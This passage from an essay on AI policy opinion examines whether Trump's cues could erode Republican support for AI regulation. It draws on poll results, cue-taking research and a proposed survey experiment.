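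Trump could also give reasons for his position. In the 2024 poll for America's New Majority Project, questions about China cut the Republican lead for limits on AI by 32 points. The effects of a Trump endorsement and the China argument may well overlap, because a Republican who trusts Trump on China has probably heard the argument already. If the two effects added together in full, most Republican majorities for AI rules would disappear.

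Low salience helps leaders because voters who care little about an issue seldom punish a leader over it and are easier to persuade when they disagree with him.

#### The missing experiment

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how leaders' cues affect views on AI policy. The experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* varied whether AI was used in the workplace, policing or warfare, along with its risks and benefits, but not which politician supported a rule. The best substitute is a set of Demand Progress questions that introduced party labels partway through.

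| Question on blocking state AI laws | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| No party named: should states be allowed to make their own AI laws? | 47% yes, 41% no | 57% yes, 30% no |
| Parties named: which side's argument about the defence bill do you agree with? | 32% Democrats' side, 44% Republicans' side | 65% Democrats' side, 16% Republicans' side |

Both groups moved towards their own party's position after learning what it was. This is consistent with cue-taking, but the comparison is far from an experiment because the later question also mentioned the defence bill and offered new arguments.

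Later in the survey, the pollsters asked whether there should be a single national standard that states could not exceed or a federal minimum that they could. Republicans chose the single standard by 46% to 38%. When the next question described a federal law with transparency requirements, they favored letting states add their own rules by 44% to 40%. Republicans do not hold firm views on preemption, so Trump has his best chance of leading his voters on that issue. He would have to change many more minds on requiring developers to meet national safety standards before releasing a model, which Republicans supported by 82% to 9%.

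#### Why the gap has survived

Voters have to hear a leader's position before they can adopt it, and Trump's position on testing AI models shifted several times in 2026. Other Republicans whom voters trust, including Hawley, DeSantis and Sanders, argued against parts of it. Barber and Pope cite work by Alexander Agadjanian, who found that party cues weaken when members of the same party contradict one another.

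Voters also resist some cues. Leeper and Slothuus (2016) followed Danes before and during a referendum campaign on joining a new European institution. Party supporters who learned their party's position adopted it when it suited their existing attitude to Europe or when they had mixed feelings, but resisted it when it clashed with that attitude. Similarly, Republicans who already think AI companies are reckless could resist the message that these companies should police themselves, even when it comes from Trump.

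European populist parties have so far given their voters less to follow on AI. *Adapting to party lines* tracked the same people over time in the Netherlands and Sweden and found that those who switched to the radical right became stricter on immigration afterwards. Their views on European integration also shifted along party lines. These parties talk about both issues constantly. On AI, the AfD has published motions that few of its voters will have read, and Reform UK has no settled position for its supporters to adopt. If either party regularly campaigned against AI rules, its voters' support for those rules would be less secure than it looks now.

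Measuring the effect in the United States would take a poll of only about 700 Republicans. If half of them read Trump's position and half did not, the poll would have a good chance of detecting a shift of 0.18. ARI's May poll of 750 Republicans would probably have been large enough if it had left out his name for a randomly chosen half.
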